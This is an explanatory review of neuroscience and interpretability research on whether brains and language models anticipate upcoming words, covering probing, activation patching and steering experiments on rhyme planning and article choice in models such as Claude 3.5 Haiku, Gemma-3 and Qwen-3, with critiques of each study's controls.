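Lee, Aly and Baldassano (2021), in *Anticipation of temporally structured events in the brain*, used fMRI to record brain activity while people watched a 90-second film clip six times. They described the activity in each small area of the brain as a series of stable patterns, one for each event in the clip, and estimated when each pattern changed to the next. If a pattern began sooner in repeat viewings than in the first, the activity in that area might reflect anticipation of the event.

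In many regions, the patterns shifted earlier, by up to 15 seconds. The shifts were smaller towards the back of the brain and larger towards the front, which broadly resembles the fMRI map of forecast distances. This evidence is stronger because the slow blood response affects every viewing. It can blur the timing of a pattern, but it shouldn't by itself make the pattern appear earlier on a later viewing.

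The pattern could also appear earlier because people recognise a familiar scene faster. On the first viewing, higher brain regions may need several seconds to work out what is happening. Someone who already knows the scene can recognise it at once, so the pattern would appear sooner even if it never came before the event. Lee and colleagues also compared the brain's transitions with the points at which other people judged that one event ended and the next began. With repeated viewing, the transitions came to precede these points by one to four seconds on average, which is harder to explain as faster recognition.

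A researcher could test this further by stopping the film just before a familiar scene. If the pattern for that scene still appeared, it could not be a quick response to the scene. The experiment would also show more clearly whether the largest shifts are real anticipation.

This kind of anticipation depends on remembering a particular clip. A person hearing a new story has to predict from general knowledge of language and the world, and may not anticipate nearly as far ahead. The events in the film also last many seconds, so the shifts do not show that the brain represents individual words in advance.

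### Choosing between the designs

Each design removes some explanations at a price:

| Design | Explanation it removes | Explanation that remains | Cost in naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word after different contexts (N400) | Differences between the words themselves | Integration after the word arrives | Usually isolated sentences |
| Surprisal in stories | Effects of artificial sentences | Integration that the controls miss | Very little |
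| "A" or "an" before a noun | Integration of the noun | For a null result, readers may expect the noun later | Two words per second, with a noun after every test article |
| Different contexts, same expected word | A learned link from the expected word back to earlier ones | Contexts on similar topics | Slow reading and very predictable endings |
| Unrelated contexts, same word form | Similar topics | Chance, until others replicate it | The same, and few words are suitable |
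| Repeated film | Differences in the stimulus | Faster recognition of familiar scenes | Viewers have already seen the clip |

The most useful next experiment for testing a claim about individual words in ordinary speech would probably combine several of these features. Researchers could record the "bank" sentences at a natural speaking pace, include contexts that make the word only moderately likely, and then run the similarity analysis on the listeners' brain activity, the sound and the embeddings of the preceding words. If only the brain activity became more alike before "bank", neither the sound nor the topic would be a likely explanation. Researchers can apply the same principle to language models by writing matched prompts that lead to different words.

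## Looking for coming words in a language model's activations

The listeners in the brain studies heard words chosen by someone else, so they could at most expect the next one. A language model can be in the same position when it reads, but when it writes, it produces the next word itself, as a speaker does. It therefore helps to know how much listening and speaking differ within one brain before applying the checks from the brain studies to models.

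### Listening and speaking in the same brain

For *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations forward*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock in hospital with ECoG. The patients talked freely with staff and visitors, which gave about 50 hours of speaking (230,238 words) and 50 hours of listening (289,971 words). The researchers used Llama-2, Meta's language model, to assign each word a probability given the conversation so far. They then fitted encoding models with static embeddings and compared the most probable 30% of words with the least probable 30%.

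Between 500 and 100 ms before a word began, the inferior frontal gyrus had higher brain scores for probable words when the patients listened, and for improbable words when they spoke. The reversal remained when the researchers used only words that occurred in both groups. Speakers also paused 100 to 150 ms longer before improbable words.

The listening result is weak evidence of prediction because it is the same predictability advantage that Schönmann and colleagues found in recorded speech. The speaking result is harder to explain without a representation of the coming word. Improbable words are less closely related to the words before them, so stimulus dependencies should lower their scores before onset, not raise them. The longer pause complicates the comparison because the previous word interferes less with the signal during a silence, but that would only make a speaker's preparation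 easier to detect.

A speaker also knows things that aren't in the conversation, such as what happened that morning. The speaker's brain activity can therefore contain information about the next word that nobody could infer from a transcript. A language model produces the next word as a speaker does, but like a listener it has only the earlier words to go on, because its activations at any position depend only on its fixed weights and the text up to that position.

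Goldstein and colleagues argue that language models lack the processes they found in speakers, because a model chooses every word the same way, from a probability distribution. But that choice is only the last step in producing each word. The activations that produce the distribution may or may not represent a word further ahead.

### Text the model reads and text it writes

A researcher can run a model on existing text or let it continue a prompt. Someone else wrote the existing text, so a probe that predicts its later words measures what the model's activations contain about how other people's text tends to continue. The probe may fail simply because the author did something unusual. To test whether a model plans its own output, researchers should take the probe's targets from text that the model wrote.

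How well a probe can predict coming words also depends on how the model picks its tokens. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same continuation. With sampling, the continuation also depends on later random draws. Suppose a model, given the same first line, ends its second line with "rabbit" in half of its runs and "habit" in the other half. Its activations at the end of the first line are identical in every run, so the best a probe can do at that point is give each word a probability of 50%.

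During a model's initial training, the text supplies the correct next token at each position, whatever the model predicted. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) discusses the suggestion that this reduces the pressure to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", it still receives "an" and can then predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this correction, so models trained that way may have more reason to plan.

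### Predicting later tokens from a single state

To probe for later tokens, a researcher runs the model over many texts and saves its activations *h* at one layer and one position in each. The target is the token *k* places further on. The usual probe is linear:

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Softmax turns the scores for all tokens in the vocabulary into probabilities. The researcher fits *W* and *b* on some texts, tests them on others, and repeats this for each layer and distance. One baseline always guesses the most common token, and a bigram baseline guesses the token that most often follows the current one.

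*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this kind. It used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the researchers asked whether its state at "in" already contained "York". Their most successful method was to copy that state into a second run of GPT-J, at the end of a ten-token prompt optimised to bring out such information, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. At the best layer, the second run reproduced GPT-J's own later tokens with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline.

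Part of that accuracy comes from the setup. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Pal and colleagues also sampled only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. When GPT-J was more than 90% confident in its next token, the method recovered the one after it 95% of the time, compared with 26% when confidence was below 30%. The bigram baseline used a single token, whereas the state at "in" could draw on more than 500 tokens of context on average, so a baseline with the same context would have been much harder to beat.

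Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, later used probes to predict tokens further ahead. They had three large open models continue ordinary text and trained the probes on 1,000 of the continuations. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing common tokens. But 1,000 continuations is a small training set for a probe that chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, so the probes may have missed a weak signal.

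*LightMTP* (2026) reports linear probes for tokens 1 to 20 steps ahead, using up to two million positions in text the models were reading. Models trained to predict several tokens at once carried more information about later tokens than ordinary models, though often less about the next one. The model with the largest gain two to five tokens ahead did worse than the ordinary models from twelve tokens onward. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave out information about later tokens that a similar network could hold, though holding it often means losing information about other tokens. The probes used a shuffled split, which may have inflated their accuracies, but this was true for all the models, so the differences between models are more reliable than the accuracies themselves.

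### Preparation, or a by-product of the present task

Even when a probe finds a later token, the model may not have computed that information for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this turns out to be useful later too. For example, a model reading about cookies and a camera may represent "wildlife" because it helps predict the next word, and the same information makes "monkeys" easier to predict six words later.

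Training can produce pre-caching because later positions use earlier states through attention, so an error at "monkeys" can change what the model learns to compute at "cookies". Wu and colleagues blocked this route with what they called myopic training, which adjusted the computation at each position only to predict the next token.

They first tried it on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At position *n*, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch *z*ₙ, which is 0 or 1, and must output:

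*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ · [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) · *x*ₙ

When the switch is 0, the answer is the current number. When it is 1, the model needs the sines of ten earlier numbers, which are easier to compute one at a time, as each number arrives, than all at once. Ordinary models computed them as the numbers arrived. With the switch on 30% of the time, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

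A linear probe also decoded sin(10*x*ₙ) from the ordinary model's activations at position *n*. This is unusually good probing evidence, because sin(10*x*) has almost no linear relation to *x*. The probe couldn't have computed the sine from a stored copy of the input, so the model must have computed it.

On natural language, myopic training did only slightly worse than ordinary training. A small GPT-2 reached an average surprisal of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could use only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what such small models carry forward. The gap grew with model size in a second set of models, but the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the result is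 weak evidence about current systems.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way information about coming words can get into a model's activations. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the model may also compute it where it has no use. The researchers measured this in a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network represented even squares that had no effect on the next legal moves. Shared weights contributed most to these representations (a 95% interval of 2.93 to 9.91 on the paper's scale), and pre-caching contributed less (0.55 to 3.05). Even though the intervals overlap, the result shows that finding information about the future with a probe isn't enough to establish that the model put it there for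 later use.

### Probing for a whole answer or paragraph

Some newer probes look for general properties of a long output instead of particular tokens. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded models' activations on a prompt before the models wrote anything. They trained small neural networks on these activations to predict six properties of the model's greedily decoded answer, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would introduce and whether the answer would be correct. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, and the other predictions beat random guessing. Most of these results held when the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. They took this as strong evidence that models plan at least part of an answer as soon as they have read the prompt.

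But much of this information can be guessed from the prompts. A question about why oceans matter needs a longer answer than one about the capital of France. A complicated maths problem takes more steps, a story that opens beside a pond is likely to introduce a duck or a frog, and obscure medical questions attract more wrong answers. Doing better than random guessing doesn't rule out reliance on these clues. Neither does success on a second dataset, because complicated problems take more steps in both collections of maths problems.

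Dong and colleagues argue that simple correlations can't explain their results, because the information builds up over several layers. However, a model also needs several layers to work out what a prompt is asking. They also found that probes predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. But the probes had an advantage, because they were trained on many finished answers, while the models had seen a few examples at most.

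Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment. Their probes for Llama-3 8B did about as well as the original ones, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one. So the probes had found information about the animal at a position where changing the activations made little difference. The model could presumably still get the original animal from the earlier part of the prompt, which was unchanged.

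Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the whole next paragraph from one state of Llama-3.2-3B, taken at the blank line before the paragraph. They define planning at a given scale as the ability to decode content at that scale before the model writes it. One method fitted a linear map from the state to an embedding of the paragraph, which another program turned back into text. The other put the state into an empty copy of the model and let it write. The researchers compared the results with the real paragraph using a similarity score:

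| Source of the reconstructed paragraph | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| The model with no information | 0.20 |
| The state, placed in an empty copy | 0.43 |
| The model given the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| The state, through a linear map | 0.55 |
| The model given all the preceding text | 0.82 |

The state clearly contains some information about the coming paragraph, mostly its topic. When a language model separately rated the linear map's paragraphs, 76% were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared moderately detailed facts with the real one. Pochinkov and colleagues treat 0.82 as the ceiling, but it is also the score achievable from the preceding text. That text contains all the information the state has about the coming paragraph, and much that the state leaves out or stores in a form these methods can't use.

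They also tested when information about the next topic appears in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The average similarity between the decoded text and the second of two topics was 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model could be forming a plan at the break. But if the prompt asks for both topics in order, as it did in their test of individual layers, the model may just be looking up the next item in its instructions.

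### What the text alone gives away

All these probes face the problem that Schönmann and colleagues demonstrated with passive controls, that a record of the earlier words is already related to the later ones. For a language model, one can state the problem exactly. Let *c* be the text so far, *h* the activations and *w* a later word. Since the model computes *h* from *c*:

*I*(*h*; *w*) ≤ *I*(*c*; *w*)

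Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The activations cannot contain more information about the coming word than the text does. With greedy decoding, a copy of the model given the text can predict the continuation perfectly by generating it.

A text-only baseline therefore can't show that the activations contain additional information, but it can show whether the model has already done part of the computation that leads from the text to the later word. If a simple probe finds the word in the activations and a classifier of similar power can't find it in the text, the model has probably done some of that computation. How convincing this is depends on the strength of the text classifier.

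*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, used a probe on the model's activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of its answer to predict whether the final answer would be correct. It kept only cases where those tokens didn't yet state an answer. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515, barely above chance, for a few surface features of the text. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same text reached 0.641, which halved the probe's advantage. A fine-tuned language model did better still, and the activations did not beat every text-only method across questions.

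The study then compared two answers to the same question. Some signal remained, and the question's difficulty can't explain it. The answers' opening tokens still differ, so a text-only classifier needs those as input too.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues take a related precaution. They label a case "can't say" if the supposedly planned token already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to the earlier copy. This rule doesn't catch words that the prompt suggests but doesn't contain.

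### A rhyme that the first line already determines

In a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the second line has to end in something like "rabbit" or "habit". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of couplets has ten equally common rhyme sounds with four equally common words each, and that the model always rhymes. A researcher probes the activations at the line break for the last word of the second line:

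| Information used | Correct sound | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.5% |
| The first line's last word | 100% | 25% |
| The whole first line | 100% | 45% |
| Activations at the line break | 100% | 45% |

In this example, a classifier that sees only the text could find everything the probe finds. The last word of the first line is enough to get the rhyme's sound right every time, and the rest of the line helps with the exact word, since "carrot" makes "rabbit" more likely than "habit". Comparing the probe only with guessing therefore overstates the evidence that the model has chosen its rhyme.

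Ma and Rui ran such probes on models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A separate language model wrote the first lines, and each model under study completed the couplets itself. Probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word much better than probes on ordinary text predicted the token eight positions ahead, although the rhyme word was about as far away on average. They also did better than probes at the positions just after the break. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between probes at the break and probes at the next position grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

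The results on ordinary text show that linear probes don't find words eight tokens ahead in all text. But ordinary text is not a text-only baseline for couplets, because it rarely contains a word that determines the sound of another word eight tokens later. Ma and Rui's own probes at the last word of the first line provide a better comparison. These worked best in the early layers, where the activations represent little beyond the identity of that word, so knowing the word is evidently enough for much of the prediction. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break may simply accumulate information from the rhyme word that the model doesn't use later. When they changed the activations there, the rhyme changed substantially in only one of the models.

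Once the second line has begun, a text-only classifier also needs the words written so far, because they may already point to the ending. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) measured this in 23 models. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model finish what was left. For example, a model might complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick". In all 23 models, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme family more often than it belonged to other families on average.

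Maar and colleagues interpret this as backward planning, in which the model chooses words that lead to the rhyme. A shared topic could produce some of the same effect. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the second line is more likely to be too, and "light" is then a natural ending even if the model never planned a rhyme. One could check this by having the model continue the same first lines in prose and measuring how often those sentences lead to a word with the same sound.

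### Controls that are possible only with a model

Unlike brain recordings, a model's activations contain no measurement noise. This helps the researcher, because a probe trained on the activations can be compared fairly with a classifier that sees only the text. In brain studies, a noisy brain recording is compared with a clean sound recording.

Researchers can also find out what a model would have written, whereas nobody knew which words the patients in the podcast study expected. A researcher can stop an existing couplet at any point, let the model finish it, and check whether the activations are more closely related to the original ending or to the model's. This would separate the model's own choice from what usually follows in other people's writing, but it would not rule out a memory of the earlier text, because the model's ending depends on that text too.

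A second model can serve as another baseline. If its activations on the same line predict the first model's rhyme just as well, the probe is probably detecting associations that both models have learned rather than a choice specific to the model that will write the line. Myopic training could provide a stricter control, though it would take a lot of compute for large models. It produces a network that has learned to use context but was never trained to prepare for later tokens.

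The easiest control is to change the prompt. A researcher could keep "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and change only the instruction before it, asking for either a rhyming couplet or a shopping list. The model's representation of "grab it" should be much the same in both cases, but only the couplet gives the model a reason to prepare a rhyme. If a probe trained on couplets outputs "rabbit" just as confidently when the model is about to write a shopping list, the probe has probably been detecting "grab it" rather than a planned rhyme.

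## Changing a model's internal state to test whether it uses the coming word

Probing doesn't change the model, so even a well-controlled probe can't show whether the model would have written a different line without the information the probe found. To test that, a researcher has to change the information and let the model continue, which takes a few lines of code. Listening studies that only record brain activity can't do this, because nobody can replace a listener's activity at "cookies" with the activity from another story to see what happens next.

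### Patching and steering step by step

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in the property of interest. For rhyme, one first line might end in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save its activations at one layer and position, such as layer 33 at the line break.
2. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, and overwrite the activations at the same layer and position with the saved ones.
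3. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual and write the second line.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the line rhymes with "fear".

The word in the prompt remains "fright" throughout. If the model tends to rhyme with "fear", the replaced activations must have influenced the rhyme, because nothing else changed.

Steering adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from one rhyme family, did the same for another family, and added the difference during a new run:

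*h* ← *h* + *m*(*μ*₂ − *μ*₁)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and position, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the two averages, and *m* is the strength, set to 1.5. Averaging removes most of what is specific to single lines, but it does not remove a topic that many lines in a rhyme family share.

Researchers can also make narrower edits by suppressing or strengthening a single feature of the model's activations. An auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, represents the activations as a long list of these features. Most features are zero at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit".

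### Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, edited features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

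The words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Without the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison.

The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features while adding a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this edit at each position in turn, and it affected the final word only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

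That 70% result shows that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers insert at the line break, but not how often Haiku puts one there itself. For example, "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so Haiku is unlikely to have planned it for a poem whose first line ends in "light". Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of Haiku's own planning because it removes something that was already there.

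How often Haiku plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either their auxiliary network missed these features in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are cases where it worked.

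### A formal test on rhymes and code

Nainani and colleagues applied their two-part definition of planning to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model. To decide whether a feature points to a later token, they checked which tokens it would promote if the model had to produce output immediately. They then subtracted the feature and looked for the three changes the definition requires. Testing every feature at every layer and position would take about 42 million runs for a 100-token prompt, so they searched only among features that help explain the next token.

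Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both parts of the test, so by this definition Gemma improvised the rhyme, whereas Haiku had planned it. The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step.

The researchers also studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma on 60 short Python tasks that it solves. Their procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave neither label to the other 36. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second element, which Python calls element 1. When the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, a feature for the later "1" was active. After the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1", so the program failed.

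The version of Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for two competing continuations of a formula, and suppressing the features for the wrong continuation led it to the right answer.

A feature can also pass the test without being part of a plan. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature to pass the test for the "2" in the factor (*n* + 2) was at the word "find" in the instructions. Judging by the prompts' wording, "find" comes just before the words that say what to find. A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so the model couldn't yet have planned a formula for tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing the feature probably disturbed how the model read the task. Suppressing random features equally strongly at the same word would show how often disturbance alone leads to a pass.

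### Planning for "accountant" before writing "an"

Hanna and Ameisen use a similar two-part definition of planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

In one task, models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

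Features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely when a model had succeeded. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely when it had failed, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

An "accountant" feature might also promote "an" simply because its direction in the model's activations is similar to the direction for "an". To check this, the researchers repeated the edit while holding all other features fixed, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. This effect was much weaker than that of the original edit. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through other features that promote "an", as one would expect if the model uses the coming noun to choose the article.

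The results for couplets were weaker. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas it normally rhymes about 60% of the time. But the earlier words in the second line didn't prepare for the new rhyme. With the steering still on, the model produced that rhyme just as often after its original words as after the words it had written under steering. In these models, features that signal that a line is about to end seem to direct attention back to the first line's rhyme, so the model retrieves the sound shortly before it needs it.

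### Finding where the rhyme is and where it matters

Ma and Rui looked for where in the network a probe can predict the rhyme word and where changing the internal state affects the rhyme. They call a position "planning-compatible" if a probe there predicts the rhyme word much better than probes elsewhere, and a "causally active planning site" if patching it redirects the rhyme. They tested for both in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

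Probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the next position in the largest Qwen3 model, the largest Llama-3 model, and Gemma-3 models of every size. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

For patching, they wrote five pairs of prompts with first lines ending in words such as "fright" and "fear" or "doom" and "dread". The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line. For each pair, they sampled 20 completions at every layer and position tested. They also patched all the layers at once, which gave these results for four of the models:

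| Model | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to patching at the line break. Three of the Qwen3 models reached 7% there, with intervals from 3% to 14%, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it describes every other model's interval as including zero. One of the three was the smallest model, in which patching the last word changed the rhyme only 1% of the time, so its 7% is more likely to come from accidental rhymes than from a plan.

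Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that the position controlling the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30 of 62. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, with an interval from 48% to 78%. Steering produced the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

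Ma and Rui then looked for the part of the network that moves the information. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head copies information from earlier positions, using its own weights. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. The top three gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

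A stricter version of the experiment tested only the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. The researchers changed only the last word's activations and recorded what the five heads passed to the line break. They then inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads, or with heads that attend to the comma, had no effect.

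The controls are convincing evidence that a few heads account for most of the effect at the line break, but the figure of 90% is much less certain. Both rates come from the same five pairs of prompts, and the interval around their ratio extends above 100%. Using five heads also worked best on those pairs; the rate was 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen.

### Information that a probe can find but the model doesn't use

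In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the rhyme from the line break, yet replacing the model's entire internal state there almost never changes the rhyme. This makes sense because later positions can attend directly to "fright", so they don't need a copy of the rhyme at the line break.

The size of the probe's advantage doesn't reliably show which models use the information. The probe had a clear advantage in Gemma-3 models of every size, but patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 1% of the time in the three smaller models. A successful probe is a good reason to run a patching experiment at that position, but the experiment is still needed to test whether the model uses the information.

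The high rates for the last word also aren't necessarily evidence of planning. In the first few layers, replacing the activations at "fright" with those at "fear" is almost the same as editing the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would then attend to "fear" and rhyme with it. Four of the five successful examples that Ma and Rui print come from layers 0 to 2. Patching there confirms that the model uses the word it has to rhyme with, but it must do this whether or not it plans the rhyme in advance.

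### A plan stored in more than one place

When patching has no effect, the model may still be using the patched position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's preference for the original rhyme over the new one is the sum of two contributions, *a* from the last word and *b* from the line break. If the preference is measured in log-odds, the probability of the new rhyme is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*a* + *b*))

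Let *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. Without patching, the new rhyme has a probability of 0.7%. Patching the line break reverses the sign of *b*, which lowers the sum from 5 to 3 and raises the probability to only 4.7%. Reversing the signs of both *a* and *b* raises it to 99.3%. The line break supplies a fifth of the preference in this example, but a researcher with 100 samples would see the new rhyme in about five of them and could easily dismiss those as accidents.

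Patching all the layers at one position, as Ma and Rui did, replaces copies of the information in different layers but not copies at other positions. Patching several positions at once would replace those too. Comparing the probabilities of the two rhymes directly also helps, because a probability can shift noticeably before the model writes a different word. Hanna and Ameisen raise the same concern about their animal-story experiment, where patching the end of the prompt rarely changed the animal. If several features carry the choice, a researcher may need to change all of them.

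Larger samples make smaller effects detectable. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) patched the line break at every layer in small open models and got the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment could detect a change as small as about 1.4 percentage points, so the line break probably matters little on its own in these models.

### An edit that creates the plan

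A successful edit shows that the model can use the inserted state, but the model might not use anything like it without the edit. Ma and Rui mention this as an open question about their own result, since the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when a researcher has put it there.

The control is to remove information instead of inserting it. A researcher could replace the line break's activations with an average over many different rhymes, or stop later positions from attending to the line break. If the model still rhymes just as well, it doesn't need what was stored there. Some indirect evidence already suggests that Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the line break. Patching the last word stops working after about layer 30, so later layers no longer seem to get the rhyme from that word, and the line break is an obvious alternative source.

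The choice of feature also matters, as Jacopin shows by repeating the injection experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using features chosen for the words they directly promote. Injecting a feature at the line break made its word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. The edit was strong, but it pushed the model to write the word immediately. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a completed rhyme, which makes those features more likely to prepare for a later word.

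When the prompt ended just before the rhyme word, edits in these small models worked almost only at the final position. Many random features also had their largest effect there, because an edit right before the output influences it most directly. So the position where an edit works best may not be where the model selected the rhyme word. The size of the effect was more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen feature raised the injected word's probability to 48%, while no random feature raised the word it most promoted above 0.0004%.

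### States the network never reaches by itself

Strong edits can also produce activations unlike any the model computes from real text. The output may then change because the network has stopped working properly. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed some features very strongly, the model wrote broken code or kept repeating "the". These outputs technically passed their test because the later token disappeared, so they label such cases "can't say".

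Patching reduces this risk because the inserted activations come from a real run, but the combination can still be unusual. One position contains activations from a line about fear, while the rest of the network has processed a line about fright. Ma and Rui therefore also tried inserting zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither regularly produced the new rhyme, so a general disturbance doesn't explain their results.

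However, they ran these two controls at the last word, while the main claim is about the line break. They also counted only the new rhyme, so a garbled line would have scored zero, just like a normal line without that rhyme. A useful control would patch in the activations at the line break from a different first line with the *same* rhyme. If the model still writes a fluent line that rhymes, replacing the activations does little damage by itself.

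Reporting results at several strengths is also useful, along with a random edit of the same size at each. Jacopin found the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations of model and transcoder. An effect that appears only at one extreme strength is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

### Why the studies disagree about planning

The studies differ in their models and methods, but also in what they count as planning:

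| Study | What changing the earlier state must do | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | No formal rule; they looked for changes in the rhyme and the words before it | Planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in selected examples |
| Nainani and colleagues | Change the next token and a later one, and remove the target | Improvisation in Gemma-2-2B, on the carrot couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Change the target, and make the words before it suit the new target | Forward but little backward planning in Qwen-3 |
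| Ma and Rui | Redirect the rhyme | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | Redirect the rhyme, and make the words before it lead there | Planning in all 23 models |

The measurements in the last two rows largely agree. The studies disagree mainly about whether an effect at the last word of the first line counts as evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at that word, but at the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Gemma2 9B is smaller than Gemma-3-12B, which didn't respond at the line break at all, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses that position.

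Maar and colleagues have another reason for calling it planning. When they had a model finish its steered lines without seeing the first line, it produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines. So the words before the ending had adapted to the new rhyme, though some of this could be because the steering also changed the topic.

Hanna and Ameisen found no such adaptation, but they left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word. That may have pushed the model so strongly towards the new rhyme that slightly more suitable words made no visible difference. Running both tests on the same steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

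The two groups also differ on "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues could shift the article in all 23 models by steering towards a different noun at the end of a question. Without steering, only the largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen analysed reliably chose "an" when the noun required it. A small model may be able to match an article to a coming noun but often fail to activate the noun early enough. Whether this counts as planning depends on whether we judge the model by what it can do after an edit or by what it normally does.

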